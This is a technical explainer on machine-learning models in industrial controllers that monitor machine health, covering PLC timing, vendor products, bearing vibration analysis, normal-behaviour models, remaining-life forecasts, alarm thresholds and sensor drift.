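# Learned models in industrial controllers that monitor machine health: how they work, how they are validated and how they fail

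## What a health-monitoring controller is and how much a model may decide

Factories, power stations and waterworks run their machinery with industrial controllers. A controller is an industrial computer, typically a programmable logic controller (PLC), that reads sensors, runs a program and sets actuators such as valves and motor drives in a fixed, repeating cycle. Engineers have traditionally written the program's rules by hand, such as a rule that closes a valve when a tank is full. Some controllers now also hold a model, trained on recorded sensor data, that estimates how worn or damaged a machine is. An operator may read the estimate and do nothing about it. The program may also use the estimate to slow or stop the machine, in which case an error in the model changes what the plant does.

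### The controller's cycle

A PLC begins each cycle by copying its inputs, the state of every switch and the value of every sensor, into memory. It then runs the program on that copy, so that no value changes halfway through a calculation. Last, it writes the results to the outputs, for example to close a contactor or give a drive a new speed. After some housekeeping, such as communication with other computers, the cycle starts again. On ordinary machinery, a cycle takes from a few milliseconds to a few tens of milliseconds. Fast packaging and assembly machines need shorter cycles. The Japanese automation company Omron offers 125 microseconds on its quickest line, whose data sheet, *マシンオートメーションコントローラ NX7*, describes cameras, drives and other devices that work in step with the program.

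The PLC's cycle time has a fixed limit so that designers can calculate the longest time it may take to react. If the cycle is 10 milliseconds and a limit switch closes just after the PLC has read its inputs, the PLC detects the change at the next read, almost 10 milliseconds later. It may then need up to 10 more to run the program and write the output. The reaction therefore takes at most about 20 milliseconds, plus any delay from the switch and the actuator.

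Many control calculations also treat the length of the cycle as a constant. If a temperature rises by 0.2 °C between two reads that should be 100 milliseconds apart, the program calculates a rate of 2 °C per second. If the cycle has stretched to 200 milliseconds, the true rate is half that, and any correction based on the calculated rate is twice as strong as it should be. Simple PLCs start each cycle as soon as the last one ends, so the cycle length varies a little. For calculations that assume a constant length, engineers use a task that starts at a set interval. A watchdog timer puts the PLC into a fault state if the program overruns.

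A learned model has to fit into this scheme, and its longest possible running time matters far more than its average. A small set of decision trees suits a PLC well because an engineer can work out the maximum number of comparisons it will make, and laboratory tests on small controllers can measure how long those take. A heavier model can run in a low-priority task that uses leftover time, or on another processor, and the control program then reads the latest available result. That result may be many cycles old, which makes no difference for a bearing that wears out over months but may matter for a gripper that has just jammed.

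### Asset health and the three tasks

Asset health means how far a machine is from failing to do its job, judged from measurements. No sensor reads it directly. Flow, for example, is an unreliable sign of a pump's health, because a pump can deliver full flow on a bearing that will seize next week, and a healthy pump delivers nothing if an upstream valve is shut. A model's output about asset health is called a health estimate, and its form depends on the task.

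Detecting a fault means telling whether the machine behaves differently from when it was healthy. A model can learn to do this from data on healthy operation alone, which most plants have plenty of, and it outputs an anomaly score or an alarm. Identifying a fault means determining which one it is, such as a worn bearing, a bent shaft, or cavitation, in which vapour bubbles collapse and pit the pump's impeller. A model usually needs labelled examples of each fault to do this, and a well-run plant has few. Estimating remaining useful life, the operating time before the machine no longer meets its requirement, is the hardest to supply with data. The model needs histories of similar machines that ran to failure, and these are scarce because maintenance crews work to prevent failures.

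The tasks also support different decisions. An anomaly score is enough to send a technician to inspect the machine. Ordering the right part requires knowing the fault type, and deciding whether the repair can wait until the next planned shutdown requires a rough estimate of remaining life.

### Where the models run

Plant engineers commonly sort the computers on a site by the Purdue model, which arranges networks in levels from field devices at the bottom to business systems at the top. In joint government guidance from 2025, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, use these levels to show where AI can be used in a plant. Their examples include both established and potential uses, so they don't show how common each use is.

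| Purdue level | What sits there | Example uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of the data for training and for spotting deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as PLCs | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operator screens for one process or line | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators |
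| 3 | Site-wide servers, including the historian, a database of past readings | Prediction of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Analysis of plant data together with business data |

A model inside the controller receives the signals at full speed and can pass its result to the control program without crossing a network, but it runs on the same computer as that program. A module in the same rack, or an industrial PC next to it, has its own processor and can stall without lengthening the control cycle. Any control program that uses its output needs a rule for what to do when the output stops. Sometimes one device combines both arrangements. The standard version of Omron's NY5 industrial PC runs the control software and Windows side by side, and Omron states that control continues if Windows crashes.

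A site server has years of history from many machines, so it is well suited to tracking slow wear and comparing sister pumps. But historians often store a reading only every few seconds or minutes, which is far too infrequent to capture raw vibration. Engineers can split the work by having a computer near the machine reduce the vibration to a summary, such as its average strength over a second, which the server then tracks for months.

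The level at which a model runs does not determine how much influence it has. A model on a level 3 server can send a new speed to the PLC, while a model in the PLC might only turn on a lamp.

### Two products

Omron's AI controller, described in Control Design's *Omron AI controller for predictive maintenance* (May 2019), runs the model itself. The controller collects signals over a frame, for instance one stroke of a pneumatic cylinder, and reduces them to at most 16 feature values, such as the average, maximum or standard deviation. An isolation forest, a set of decision trees that flags readings that are easy to separate from the rest, then classifies the frame as normal, alarm level 1 or alarm level 2. An engineer builds the model beforehand in a Windows program and transfers it to the controller. Omron's data sheet *Artificial Intelligence Machine Automation Controller* (December 2024)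 lists a limit of 128 separate "equipment events", so an alarm can point to a particular mechanism. Omron sells this as predictive maintenance, but the model only detects faults at two alarm levels and doesn't estimate remaining life.

The speed claims come from Omron's 2021 brochure with the same title, *Artificial Intelligence Machine Automation Controller*. Omron claims that the controller samples signals as often as every 125 microseconds, calculates a result in "several tens of microseconds" and feeds it back to control in real time. The product page for the larger model, Omron's *NX701-Z700*, lists a control cycle of 125 microseconds, so a 50-microsecond calculation would take two fifths of a cycle. However, the calculation starts only after the frame has ended, so the model cannot detect a fault early in a long frame until then. The brochure gives no rate of missed faults or false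 alarms.

LogixAI, from the American company Rockwell Automation, started out as a module beside the controller. Rockwell Automation's *Under a Watchful AI* (2019) describes how the module plugs into the control chassis, collects the controller's data and builds its own model during an initial training period, without a data scientist. By Rockwell's account, it can then detect anomalies and raise alarms on the operator's screen, or act as a virtual sensor, which estimates a hard-to-measure quantity from ones that are easy to measure. Rockwell's example is the humidity of a breakfast bar that is already wrapped. Since version 3.00, released in January 2024 (Rockwell Automation, 2024), customers can also install the software on an industrial PC or a virtual machine, so the name LogixAI no longer indicates where the model runs. Rockwell promoted that version for product quality and virtual sensors,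 and did not mention machine wear in the announcement.

Both products were still in the vendors' catalogues in 2026. In January, Omron listed its two AI lines in *NX-series NX701 Artificial Intelligence CPU Units* and *NY-series Artificial Intelligence Controller*. In May, the distributor DigiKey's page *NX701-Z700* listed the larger model as active at about 224,000 Hong Kong dollars (roughly 29,000 US dollars), with none in stock and a lead time of 13 weeks. The evidence that LogixAI was still on sale is weaker. In April, Rockwell Automation's shop page *FactoryTalk Analytics LogixAI* described the software but gave no price. In September, the company's *Analytics and Data Software Technical Documentation* still offered the LogixAI installation guide and release notes, which is evidence of support more than of sales.

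### Four degrees of authority

Suppose a pump sends cooling water around a chemical reactor, and a model calculates the probability that the pump's bearing is failing. Overnight, the probability rises from 5 to 70 per cent. What happens next depends on the estimate's authority, meaning what the plant's engineers allow it to trigger.

The controller may only display the model's output. The operator's screen then shows a figure, such as 70 per cent, and nothing happens unless the operator acts. A wrong figure takes some of the operator's attention, and if wrong figures are frequent, operators stop looking at the display.

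When the software has authority to advise, it recommends an inspection of the bearing. A false alarm then takes an hour or two of a technician's time. A missed fault leaves the plant no worse off than it would be without the model, provided the crew still makes its routine rounds. If management has cut those rounds because of the model, a missed fault does much more harm.

Designers can go further and let the program lower the pump's speed within limits, say to no less than 80 per cent of normal. In a plain circulation loop, flow falls roughly in proportion to speed, pressure with its square and power with its cube. At 80 per cent speed the pump moves about 80 per cent of the water, at 64 per cent of the pressure, for about half the power. This eases the load on the bearing but also cuts the reactor's cooling water by about a fifth, so the limit has to be based on what the reactor can tolerate,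 and ordinary program code has to enforce it whatever the model outputs. The slower pump also vibrates differently, which changes the model's next inputs.

At the highest level of authority, the program stops the pump based on the estimate. If a spare pump starts automatically, a false alarm is a nuisance. If there is no spare, stopping the pump cuts off the reactor's cooling. Stopping may then be the most dangerous action, although it is the safe one for a jammed conveyor.

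The model can be identical in all four cases, because the program and procedures around it determine how much authority it has. In Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Makes Its Way Inside Machines*, Mike Chen, a director at Omron, said the AI controller's anomaly score "empowers the programmer to make key decisions, like slow down the machine". So although the product comes with a display, the customer's programmer can give the score as much authority as the machine allows. LogixAI's output can also be used for control. In Van Meter's *All in on AI*, a set of marketing slides, the software predicts the amount in a filling operation and the automation system uses the prediction in a closed loop, meaning that the prediction changes the process that produces the next inputs. That prediction concerns the product in the container, not the machine's health.

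CISA and ASD's ACSC divide systems more coarsely, into passive ones, whose recommendations people review, and active ones, which influence control directly. The pump's display and inspection notice are passive. In practice the distinction is less sharp, because an operator who has often followed the software's advice, and been right to, will probably not think very hard about the next recommendation.

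### Drift, shift and unfamiliar inputs

A model can pass all its tests and go wrong later because its inputs have changed. Sensor drift is a slow change in a sensor's error while the quantity it measures stays the same. For example, the pressure gauge at the pump's outlet might read 0.1 bar too high in spring and 0.4 bar too high by autumn. Distribution shift is any lasting difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives, as when the plant changes to a thicker liquid and the pump's motor draws more current from that day on. An input is out of distribution when it is so unlike the training data that the model's test results don't show how reliable its output is. If the pump runs dry for the first time, for example, the model still produces a probability.

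Sensor drift and distribution shift overlap, because a drifting gauge causes a distribution shift even when the pump has not changed. Model drift is different from sensor drift. CISA and ASD's ACSC use the term for a loss of accuracy on data that the training set did not represent, which can happen even when every sensor is perfectly calibrated.

Cold weather can cause false alarms. Omron's brochure gives the example of a monitor that relies on general features such as the average and has a threshold set at 40 °C. The monitor wrongly flags a normal reading at 10 °C as an error, and does the same with the normal state just after start-up. Omron uses the example to advertise its own features, which it claims minimise such effects, though it notes that its results hold under its own test conditions.

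### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show that a worn bearing and a faulty sensor may produce the same readings, but not how often this happens in a given plant. When it does happen, no model can distinguish the two faults from those readings alone. Laboratory tests, usually on a rig with deliberately damaged parts, show that a method can separate those faults under the test conditions. Researchers can learn how a model degrades by adding drift, changing the load or withholding a type of fault from training, but only for the disturbances they thought to test.

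Field studies cover real wear and real maintenance crews, but they include few failures, and when a crew replaces a suspect bearing early, nobody can observe when it would have failed. Surveys collect what people report about their own plants, so they are more useful for learning how widely a method is used than how well it works. A case report can prove that a certain kind of failure is possible and trace how it happened, but it can't establish how often it happens. Standards set out what a committee of experts requires, without testing whether those requirements work. Vendors' documents are good evidence of what a product is meant to do, but not of how accurate it is.

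## How a model turns sensor signals into a health estimate and a decision

The fault probability on the cooling pump's display comes from several calculations. Software reduces the raw signals to a few numbers, a model turns those numbers into a health estimate, and a rule compares the estimate with a limit. The type of model usually depends on the task. A normal-behaviour model detects faults by predicting what a sensor should read on a healthy machine, a classifier identifies them, and a third type forecasts remaining useful life.

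### Classifying vibration

A rolling bearing has an inner ring that turns with the shaft, an outer ring that sits still in the housing, balls or rollers between them, and a cage that keeps the balls evenly spaced. If a flake of steel breaks out of the outer ring's track, every ball that rolls over the pit strikes its edge, and the housing rings briefly like a bell. The strikes come at a regular rate, which depends only on the bearing's dimensions and the shaft speed:

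outer-race defect frequency = (n/2) × f × (1 − (d/D) cos φ)

Here n is the number of balls, f is the shaft's rotations per second, d is the diameter of a ball, and D is the pitch diameter, the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres. The contact angle φ is the angle between the force on a ball and the radial direction, and is zero in a simple radial bearing.

When φ is zero, the formula follows from how the balls roll. The centre of each ball moves at half the speed of the inner ring's surface because the outer ring stands still. The cage therefore turns at (f/2)(1 − d/D). For a shaft at 30 Hz and a ratio d/D of 0.2, that is 12 turns per second, so nine balls strike a pit in the outer ring 9 × 12 = 108 times per second. A pit in the inner ring turns with the shaft, which makes 18 more turns per second than the cage, so the balls strike it 9 × 18 = 162 times per second. The ratio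 of 0.2 is realistic. The bearing used in *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (Muñoz Guitiérrez and Wotawa, 2025) has 7.92 mm balls on a pitch diameter of 34.55 mm, a ratio of 0.23.

A plain frequency spectrum may show no clear peak at 108 Hz, because each strike makes the housing ring at its own natural frequency, often several thousand hertz, and 108 Hz is only the rate at which the strikes repeat. Envelope analysis recovers that rate by keeping a high-frequency band of the signal, tracing the outline of its amplitude and calculating the spectrum of the outline. In *HUST bearing* (2023), a set of recordings from damaged and healthy ball bearings, the damaged bearings show peaks at their fault frequencies and the healthy one shows no apparent peaks there. Those recordings were made at constant shaft speed. If the speed rises from 30 to 33 Hz during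 a recording, the 108 Hz peak spreads towards 119 Hz. Muñoz Guitiérrez and Wotawa note that some vibration is present near these frequencies throughout a bearing's life, so the height of the peak matters as well as its position.

A classifier learns from labelled examples which peak heights are suspicious, usually combining them with more general features. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, cut vibration signals into one-second windows and calculated the envelope peaks at each fault frequency and its multiples up to the fifth. They also used general measures of the signal, including RMS and kurtosis. RMS, the square root of the average squared value, measures the overall strength of the vibration. Kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from rare, sharp spikes, and is 3 for ordinary random noise. A small new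 pit produces spikes that raise the kurtosis but hardly change the RMS. As the damage spreads along the track, the strikes merge into continuous vibration, so the RMS rises and the kurtosis can fall.

No single feature works in every case. Sánchez Andreu (2026), in *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems*, compared early and late recordings from three test-rig runs in which bearings wore out. The comparison used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen late recording scores higher than a randomly chosen early one, so 0.5 is chance. For RMS alone, the AUROC was 1.00 in one run and 0.91 in another. For kurtosis alone, it was 0.68 in one run and 0.39 in another, where the worn bearing tended to have the lower value.

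The classifier uses the features to calculate a score for each fault type. Vieira and colleagues treat "inner ring damaged" and "outer ring damaged" as separate yes-or-no questions, because a bearing can have both faults. They also warn that a "no" to every question means only that the model found none of the faults it has learned. Plant staff who take it to mean that the bearing is healthy may overlook a fault type missing from the training data.

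### Comparing measured with expected behaviour

Many machines have too few recorded faults to train a classifier. ASTRI-Horn, a prototype telescope, had three faults that stopped its operation, including a drive motor that seized in 2019 after water corroded its gears. But it had records of normal operation from September 2022 onwards, and *Multivariate time-series forecasting of ASTRI-Horn monitoring data* (2026) describes a normal-behaviour model of its motor temperatures and other signals, built from those records alone.

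Raw temperature is a poor guide to a bearing's health. *An Ensemble Learning Solution for Predictive Maintenance of Wind Turbines Main Bearing* points out that a hot bearing may simply belong to a turbine that is producing more power. A normal-behaviour model removes this effect by predicting the temperature from the present conditions. Suppose an engineer fits a straight-line formula to a year of healthy data from a motor and obtains

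expected bearing temperature = 12 + 0.9 × ambient temperature + 30 × load + 0.01 × speed

with temperatures in °C, load as a fraction of full load and speed in revolutions per minute. On a summer afternoon at 35 °C, full load and 1,500 revolutions, the formula gives 88.5 °C. The sensor reads 89 °C, so the residual, the measured value minus the predicted one, is only 0.5 °C. On a winter night at 0 °C, 40 per cent load and the same speed, the formula gives 39 °C and the sensor reads 47 °C. The residual is now 8 °C. A fixed alarm at 95 °C would have stayed silent on both occasions, although the bearing that is 42 °C cooler is the one that needs attention.

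A neural network can replace the straight line when the relationship is more complicated. Encalada-Dávila, Puruncajas and colleagues (2021), in *Wind Turbine Main Bearing Fault Prognosis Based Solely on SCADA Data*, trained one for each of 12 turbines on a Spanish wind farm. Each network predicted the temperature of the main shaft near the bearing from the ten-minute averages that the turbines already record. They report that the method can give several months' warning, but only one main bearing failed in the data, which is too few to calculate a detection rate. A much simpler model is sometimes enough. In *Data-driven online monitoring of wind turbines* (2017), the model needed only outdoor temperature to predict the temperature inside the nacelle, the housing on top of the tower.

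Adding inputs can make a fault harder to detect. If the engineer adds the temperature of the oil leaving the bearing, the model's predictions on healthy data will probably improve. But a failing bearing also heats the oil, so the predicted bearing temperature rises along with the measured one and the residual stays small.

The training data also have to come from healthy machines, which is hard to ensure. Gück, Roelofs and Faulstich (2024), in *CARE to Compare*, published data from 36 wind turbines for testing such models. They include a full year of training data in every case, so that a model can learn seasonal effects, and mark the periods when a turbine was faulty, in service or running at reduced power. For one wind farm they knew only when each fault began, so they marked the 14 days before it as faulty too. Any wear that started earlier would remain in the training data, and a model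 would learn it as normal.

The next step is to compare the residual with a threshold. Suppose the motor's residuals follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C when it is healthy. By chance, 0.135 per cent of readings would then exceed a threshold of three standard deviations, or 4.5 °C. A sensor that reports every ten minutes produces 52,560 readings a year, so it would raise about 71 false alarms a year. A plant with 500 such sensors would have nearly 100 a day.

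Engineers therefore add a persistence rule, for instance that the residual must stay above the threshold for six readings in a row. This reduces false alarms. It would eliminate nearly all of them if successive residuals were independent, but an error caused by a hot afternoon lasts all afternoon, so engineers have to measure the actual reduction on healthy data kept out of training. The rule also delays every true alarm by most of an hour. This is harmless for slow wear, but a bearing that has lost its oil may fail before the alarm. *Normal behaviour models for wind turbine vibrations* (2017) uses a different persistence rule, declaring an anomaly when the prediction error grows over several successive values.

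Some operators will want more than one threshold, so that a mild deviation leads to an inspection and a larger one to a repair. *A Scalable Predictive Maintenance Model for Detecting Wind Turbine Component Failures* (2019) describes an Italian turbine whose generator bearing failed in 2016. The bearing's health indicator crossed the first warning level on 26 April and the second on 9 May, and returned to normal after the repair.

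A threshold that works on the training data may not work on new healthy data. Sánchez Andreu set thresholds that only 0.1 per cent of healthy reference windows exceeded, then applied them to other healthy recordings from the same test-rig runs. With one neural network, the false-alarm rate was 0.05 per cent in one run and 16.6 per cent in another. Each threshold depended on the four highest values from 3,720 overlapping windows, all from early in the bearing's life, which is very little evidence for a limit that should hold for months.

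Even a reliable residual shows only that something has changed. A worn bearing, a blocked cooling duct and a drifting temperature sensor can all produce the same 8 °C residual.

### Forecasting remaining life

A point forecast of remaining useful life is a single number, such as 40 days. An interval forecast gives a range and a probability, such as an 80 per cent chance that the machine will last between 15 and 90 days. The difference matters if the next planned shutdown is 20 days away. The point forecast implies that the machine will last until then. But if the remaining 20 per cent is split evenly above and below the range, the machine has a 10 per cent chance of failing within 15 days and a somewhat higher chance of failing before the shutdown.

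A model can learn the ends of such an interval by training with the pinball loss, which penalizes forecasts that are too long and too short by different amounts. To estimate the lifetime that nine in ten machines will reach, the training software adds 0.9 points for each day a forecast is too long and 0.1 points for each day it is too short. The total is lowest when one forecast in ten is too long, so the model learns the lower end of the interval. A second model, trained with the two penalties swapped, learns the upper end.

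The shortage of run-to-failure records limits both kinds of forecast. If a crew replaces a working bearing after 14 months, the record shows only that the bearing lasted at least that long. If a developer enters this as a failure at 14 months, the model will underestimate how long bearings last. Leaving the record out has a similar effect, because the remaining records come from bearings that failed before their scheduled replacement, which are the short-lived ones. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics, can correctly account for bearings that were replaced before they failed, but it still needs some records of real failures, and these must cover several kinds of damage. Encalada-Dávila and colleagues list six kinds for bearings, including fatigue, corrosion and electrical erosion, each of which has its own causes and develops differently.

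Laboratories fill part of the gap by running bearings until they fail. Muñoz Guitiérrez and Wotawa used one of the few open datasets from such tests, in which every bearing ran at a fixed speed and load. They note that these conditions are unrealistic for electric vehicles, their intended application. They also consider forecasts for a healthy bearing "generally unreliable and arguably unnecessary", since there is no damage yet to extrapolate from. Many models therefore hold the forecast constant until the first signs of damage, then let it fall.

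Where complete life histories are scarce, a model can instead be trained on fault records to predict whether a fault will occur within a set period. Poland, Ravi and Helian (2026), in *Long-Horizon Transformer—Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi-Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance*, did this for confirmed faults within the next 7, 14 or 30 days, using data from 72 similar machines in nine factories. On 15 machines excluded from training, about 82 per cent of the model's 30-day warnings were correct, and it gave warnings for about 80 per cent of the periods that contained a fault. For a decision about the next shutdown, a probability of this kind is often more useful than an estimate of the days left before failure.

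### Physics, training data or both

The outer-race formula needs no training data, so it works on a new machine from the first day, and any engineer can check the result. But it requires the bearing's dimensions and the exact shaft speed, which plants don't always have on file. It also doesn't indicate how high the peak can rise before someone should replace the bearing. Expert rules can set that limit. *Enhancing failure prediction in nuclear industry* (2025) describes equipment that is still monitored entirely by if-then rules, with limits that depend on the operating mode and the step in the sequence. The rules are transparent, but experts have to write and maintain every one.

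Learned models can detect patterns that nobody specified in advance. Whether they outperform hand-chosen features depends on the data. Vieira and colleagues found this when they tested both on bearings absent from the training set, a precaution that many published tests omit. The table gives the average AUROC, in per cent, for three university datasets.

| Dataset | Neural network, plain spectrum | Neural network, envelope spectrum | Random forest, hand-chosen features |
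|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 93.1 | 89.6 | 85.6 |
| Paderborn | 61.9 | 80.2 | 69.7 |
| Case Western Reserve | 70.9 | 74.5 | 84.4 |

The neural network did best on the Ottawa data, which had 24 different faulty examples for training, compared with 12 for Case Western Reserve and 7 for Paderborn. On the Paderborn data it was little better than guessing until the researchers gave it the envelope spectrum, a representation based on knowledge of how bearings fail. Results on the two smaller datasets varied by 9 to 16 percentage points between training splits, so the exact ranking there is uncertain.

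Sánchez Andreu's results are mixed too. On nine bearings that ran to failure, a simple detector with ten classical features gave a usable warning for all nine, typically 74 minutes ahead. A neural network gave a usable warning for six, typically 1.5 minutes ahead. In the other set of tests, a network clearly beat the same ten features in one of three runs, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.85. However, a loading error had probably left that network with random weights, so its score is not evidence that it had learned anything about bearings from training.

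Developers can also combine the two approaches. The simplest way is to feed physical features to a learned model, as in the middle column of the table. Fink, Nejjar and colleagues (2025), in *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back*, review more elaborate methods. One of them trains a neural network to minimise a weighted sum of two errors:

total error = w₁ × (error against the measurements) + w₂ × (violation of a physical equation)

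For a bearing, the equation could be a heat balance, in which the heat stored in the metal equals the heat from friction minus the heat lost to the air. A prediction that violates this balance counts as an error even where there are no measurements to check it against. Other methods simulate faults that are too rare or dangerous to record, or require that the estimated damage never decrease.

Fink and colleagues expect such models to need fewer labelled examples and to perform better in conditions that the training data does not cover. They list drawbacks such as heavy computation, simulations that differ from the real machine, and oversimplified physical assumptions. For example, the rule that damage never decreases suits a cracked ring but would cause errors in a model of a bearing that recovers when a technician greases it. If a plant's engineers know its bearings well but have recorded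 few faults, physical features with a small learned model seem safer to start with. A neural network becomes more attractive when the plant has a large and varied collection of recorded faults.

### From a probability to an action

Suppose that a planned stop to replace the cooling pump's bearing costs 10,000 dollars and a breakdown costs 200,000. If the plant replaces a healthy bearing, it wastes 10,000 dollars (C_false). If it leaves a failing one in place, it pays 200,000 when it could have paid 10,000, so the mistake costs 190,000 (C_miss). Let p be the probability that the bearing will fail before the next opportunity to replace it. Waiting then has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Acting is cheaper when

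p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

and solving for p gives the rule

act when p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

With these costs, the threshold is 10,000 / 200,000, or 5 per cent. At exactly 5 per cent, both choices have an expected cost of 9,500 dollars. Just above it, waiting costs more on average because a breakdown is so expensive, though many people would hesitate to stop a pump that has almost a 95 per cent chance of being fine.

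The threshold depends on the action as well as the machine. An inspection that costs 500 dollars and reliably finds the fault is worth ordering once the probability reaches about 0.3 per cent. If the pump has no spare and an unnecessary stop would ruin a batch worth 190,000 dollars, the threshold for stopping rises to 50 per cent. An estimate of 20 per cent would then justify sending a technician, but not letting the controller stop the pump.

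The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that of the cases to which the model assigns a 5 per cent probability, about 5 in 100 have the fault. Suppose a model outputs 4 per cent for bearings of which 12 per cent are failing. The program waits, at an expected cost of 22,800 dollars per bearing, when acting would have cost 8,800. The AUROC doesn't reveal this problem, because dividing all of a model's probabilities by three leaves the machines in the same order and the AUROC unchanged.

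Because faults are rare, developers often give faulty examples extra weight in training, as Poland and colleagues did, to keep the model from neglecting them. This weighting upsets the model's calibration. If 1 machine in 100 is faulty and the weighting makes the faulty and healthy groups count equally, the odds that the model outputs are 99 times too high, and a true probability of 5 per cent appears as 84 per cent. A program that acts on any output above 5 per cent would then stop machines whose real chance of a fault is as low as about 1 in 1,900. Developers can convert the outputs back or, like Poland and colleagues, choose the alarm threshold on separate data. An anomaly score, such as the one from Omron's AI controller, is not a probability, so it can't be used in the cost rule until someone has established how often each score precedes a fault.

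Checking a model's calibration is slow because it takes many cases. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 200 cases a 5 per cent probability of a fault, about 10 should turn out to have one, but chance alone could produce anywhere from 4 to 16. A single plant may need years to collect 200 such cases.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company has 1,000 motors, 10 of which are developing a fault. Its monitor detects 95 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of healthy motors. On average, it will raise 9.5 true alarms (95 per cent of 10) and 19.8 false ones (2 per cent of 990). Only about one alarm in three is true, even though both error rates look small, because there are 99 healthy motors for every faulty one.

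Overall accuracy does not show this. The monitor classifies about 98 per cent of the motors correctly, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would classify about 99 per cent correctly. Vieira and colleagues advise against using accuracy partly for this reason, and partly because a missed fault usually costs far more than a false alarm.

At the costs above, the alarms are still well worth having. If the company replaces a bearing after every alarm, it wastes 198,000 dollars on healthy motors and loses 95,000 on the faults the monitor misses. Without a monitor, the ten faults would cost it 1.9 million. If a technician first checks each flagged motor for 500 dollars and can reliably tell which ones are healthy, the cost of the false alarms drops to about 10,000 dollars. These sums don't include the risk that technicians who find nothing wrong two times out of three will start to ignore the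 alarms.

A false-alarm rate also needs a time period. If the 2 per cent applies to each check and the monitor checks every motor daily, the company could get about 20 false alarms a day.

The error rates in the example are optimistic compared with laboratory tests on unfamiliar bearings. When Vieira and colleagues set their best Ottawa model to detect 90 per cent of faults, its false alarm rate was 6.5 per cent for inner-ring damage and 46 per cent for cage damage. Among the 1,000 motors, the inner-ring rate would produce 9 true alarms and 64 false ones, so about one alarm in eight would be correct.

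The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common faults are, so one fleet's figure doesn't apply to a fleet with a different fault rate. In the test by Poland and colleagues, 82 per cent of the 30-day warnings were right, and about 27 per cent of the periods contained a fault. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, a much smaller share of warnings would be right at a plant where 1 per cent of periods contain a fault.

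## Why drift and unfamiliar conditions mislead a model

A motor bearing may read 8 °C hotter than a normal-behaviour model predicts because the sensor has drifted, the machine has changed (through wear, for instance), or its duty has changed. Duty means the work the machine does and the conditions it works in. If the plant starts pumping a hotter liquid, for example, heat travels along the shaft to the bearing, and a model whose only inputs are ambient temperature, load and speed cannot account for it.

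A drifting sensor needs calibration, a worn bearing needs replacement, and a new operating duty calls for retraining the model. The most harmful mistake is retraining the model when the cause is a worn bearing or a faulty sensor, because the model then learns to treat the fault as normal.

### Why one sensor is not enough

A single reading combines all three causes:

reading = healthy value at the present duty + effect of wear + sensor error

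A bearing's temperature reading combines the effects of duty and wear with any sensor error. If other inputs describe the duty well, the model can work out its effect and subtract it, but the residual still combines wear and sensor error. A residual of 8 °C could come from wear that adds 6 °C and a sensor error of 2 °C, or from a healthy bearing and a sensor error of 8 °C. A longer record doesn't separate the two, because slow wear and slow sensor drift can produce identical series of readings.

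The timing of a change in a signal can suggest whether it comes from wear or recalibration, because wear usually develops gradually, whereas a technician can recalibrate a sensor in minutes. *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2025) describes blade-load signals from wind turbines that changed substantially in the years before 2018, probably because of recalibration. One turbine's signals also drifted downwards in a period with no sign of recalibration. The study recommended that the manufacturer, Vestas, check that turbine on site, since the data alone could not confirm a fault.

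Changes in duty can alter a machine's readings as much as wear does. *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (2026) reports that ordinary changes in flight conditions move the readings about as much as thousands of flight hours of wear. *Liquid Latent State Dynamics for Interpretable Turbofan Degradation Modeling* (2026) divides a neural network's internal state into one part for wear and another for operating conditions, and forecasts remaining life from the wear part alone. The designers intend that part to represent wear, but they still have to test whether it behaves like wear.

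A model sometimes needs a machine's operating history as well as its present conditions. A bearing that ran at full load all morning is still hot at noon, even if the load has since dropped. *Disentangling Slow and Fast Temporal Dynamics in Degradation Inference* (2025) warns that the size of a residual, which engineers often use as a health indicator, also depends on this history.

Software can try to correct a drifting sensor without a reference instrument by adjusting its readings until their distribution matches an earlier one. *Correcting Sensor-Induced Distribution Drift with Wasserstein Adversarial Learning* (2026) proposes this for experimental detectors, where nobody can observe the ageing directly. The method suits a detector whose surroundings stay the same. If a bearing actually runs 3 °C hotter than last year, the same correction would remove that rise from the readings, even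 though it is evidence of wear.

### What redundancy and physics add

Extra sensors help detect faults when physical equations link their readings. *Optimal Sensor Placement in Lithium-Ion Battery Pack for Fault Detection and Isolation* (Cheng, D'Arpino and Rizzoni, 2020) shows how much each sensor adds for a single battery cell. Its model of a healthy cell has four equations and five unknowns: current, terminal voltage, open-circuit voltage, charge and temperature. Each sensor adds one equation. With one sensor, there are just enough equations to calculate the unknowns and none left over as a check, so no fault is detectable in this analysis.

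Software can check a battery cell's current sensor against its voltage sensor. It uses the measured current to calculate how much charge remains and what the voltage should be, then compares that with the measured voltage. But a mismatch doesn't show which sensor is wrong. If the cell's internal resistance is 0.01 ohm, a current sensor that reads 10 amperes too high initially creates the same 0.1-volt mismatch as a voltage sensor that reads 0.1 volts too high. A short circuit inside the cell can also create a mismatch. Cheng and colleagues found that some pairs of sensors can detect every fault they considered, but no pair can tell any of those faults apart from the others.

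With three suitable sensors, the equations isolate every fault except a short circuit outside the cell, which looks the same as a fault in the sensor that measures the load current. Adding a second load-current sensor distinguishes the two faults, because both sensors would still agree during a real short circuit. Measuring a fourth quantity instead doesn't distinguish them.

The analysis counts equations, so it gives the best case. It assumes the equations are correct, ignores noise, and treats the cell's resistance and capacity as constants. Both change as a battery ages, so the result covers short circuits and sensor faults but not gradual wear.

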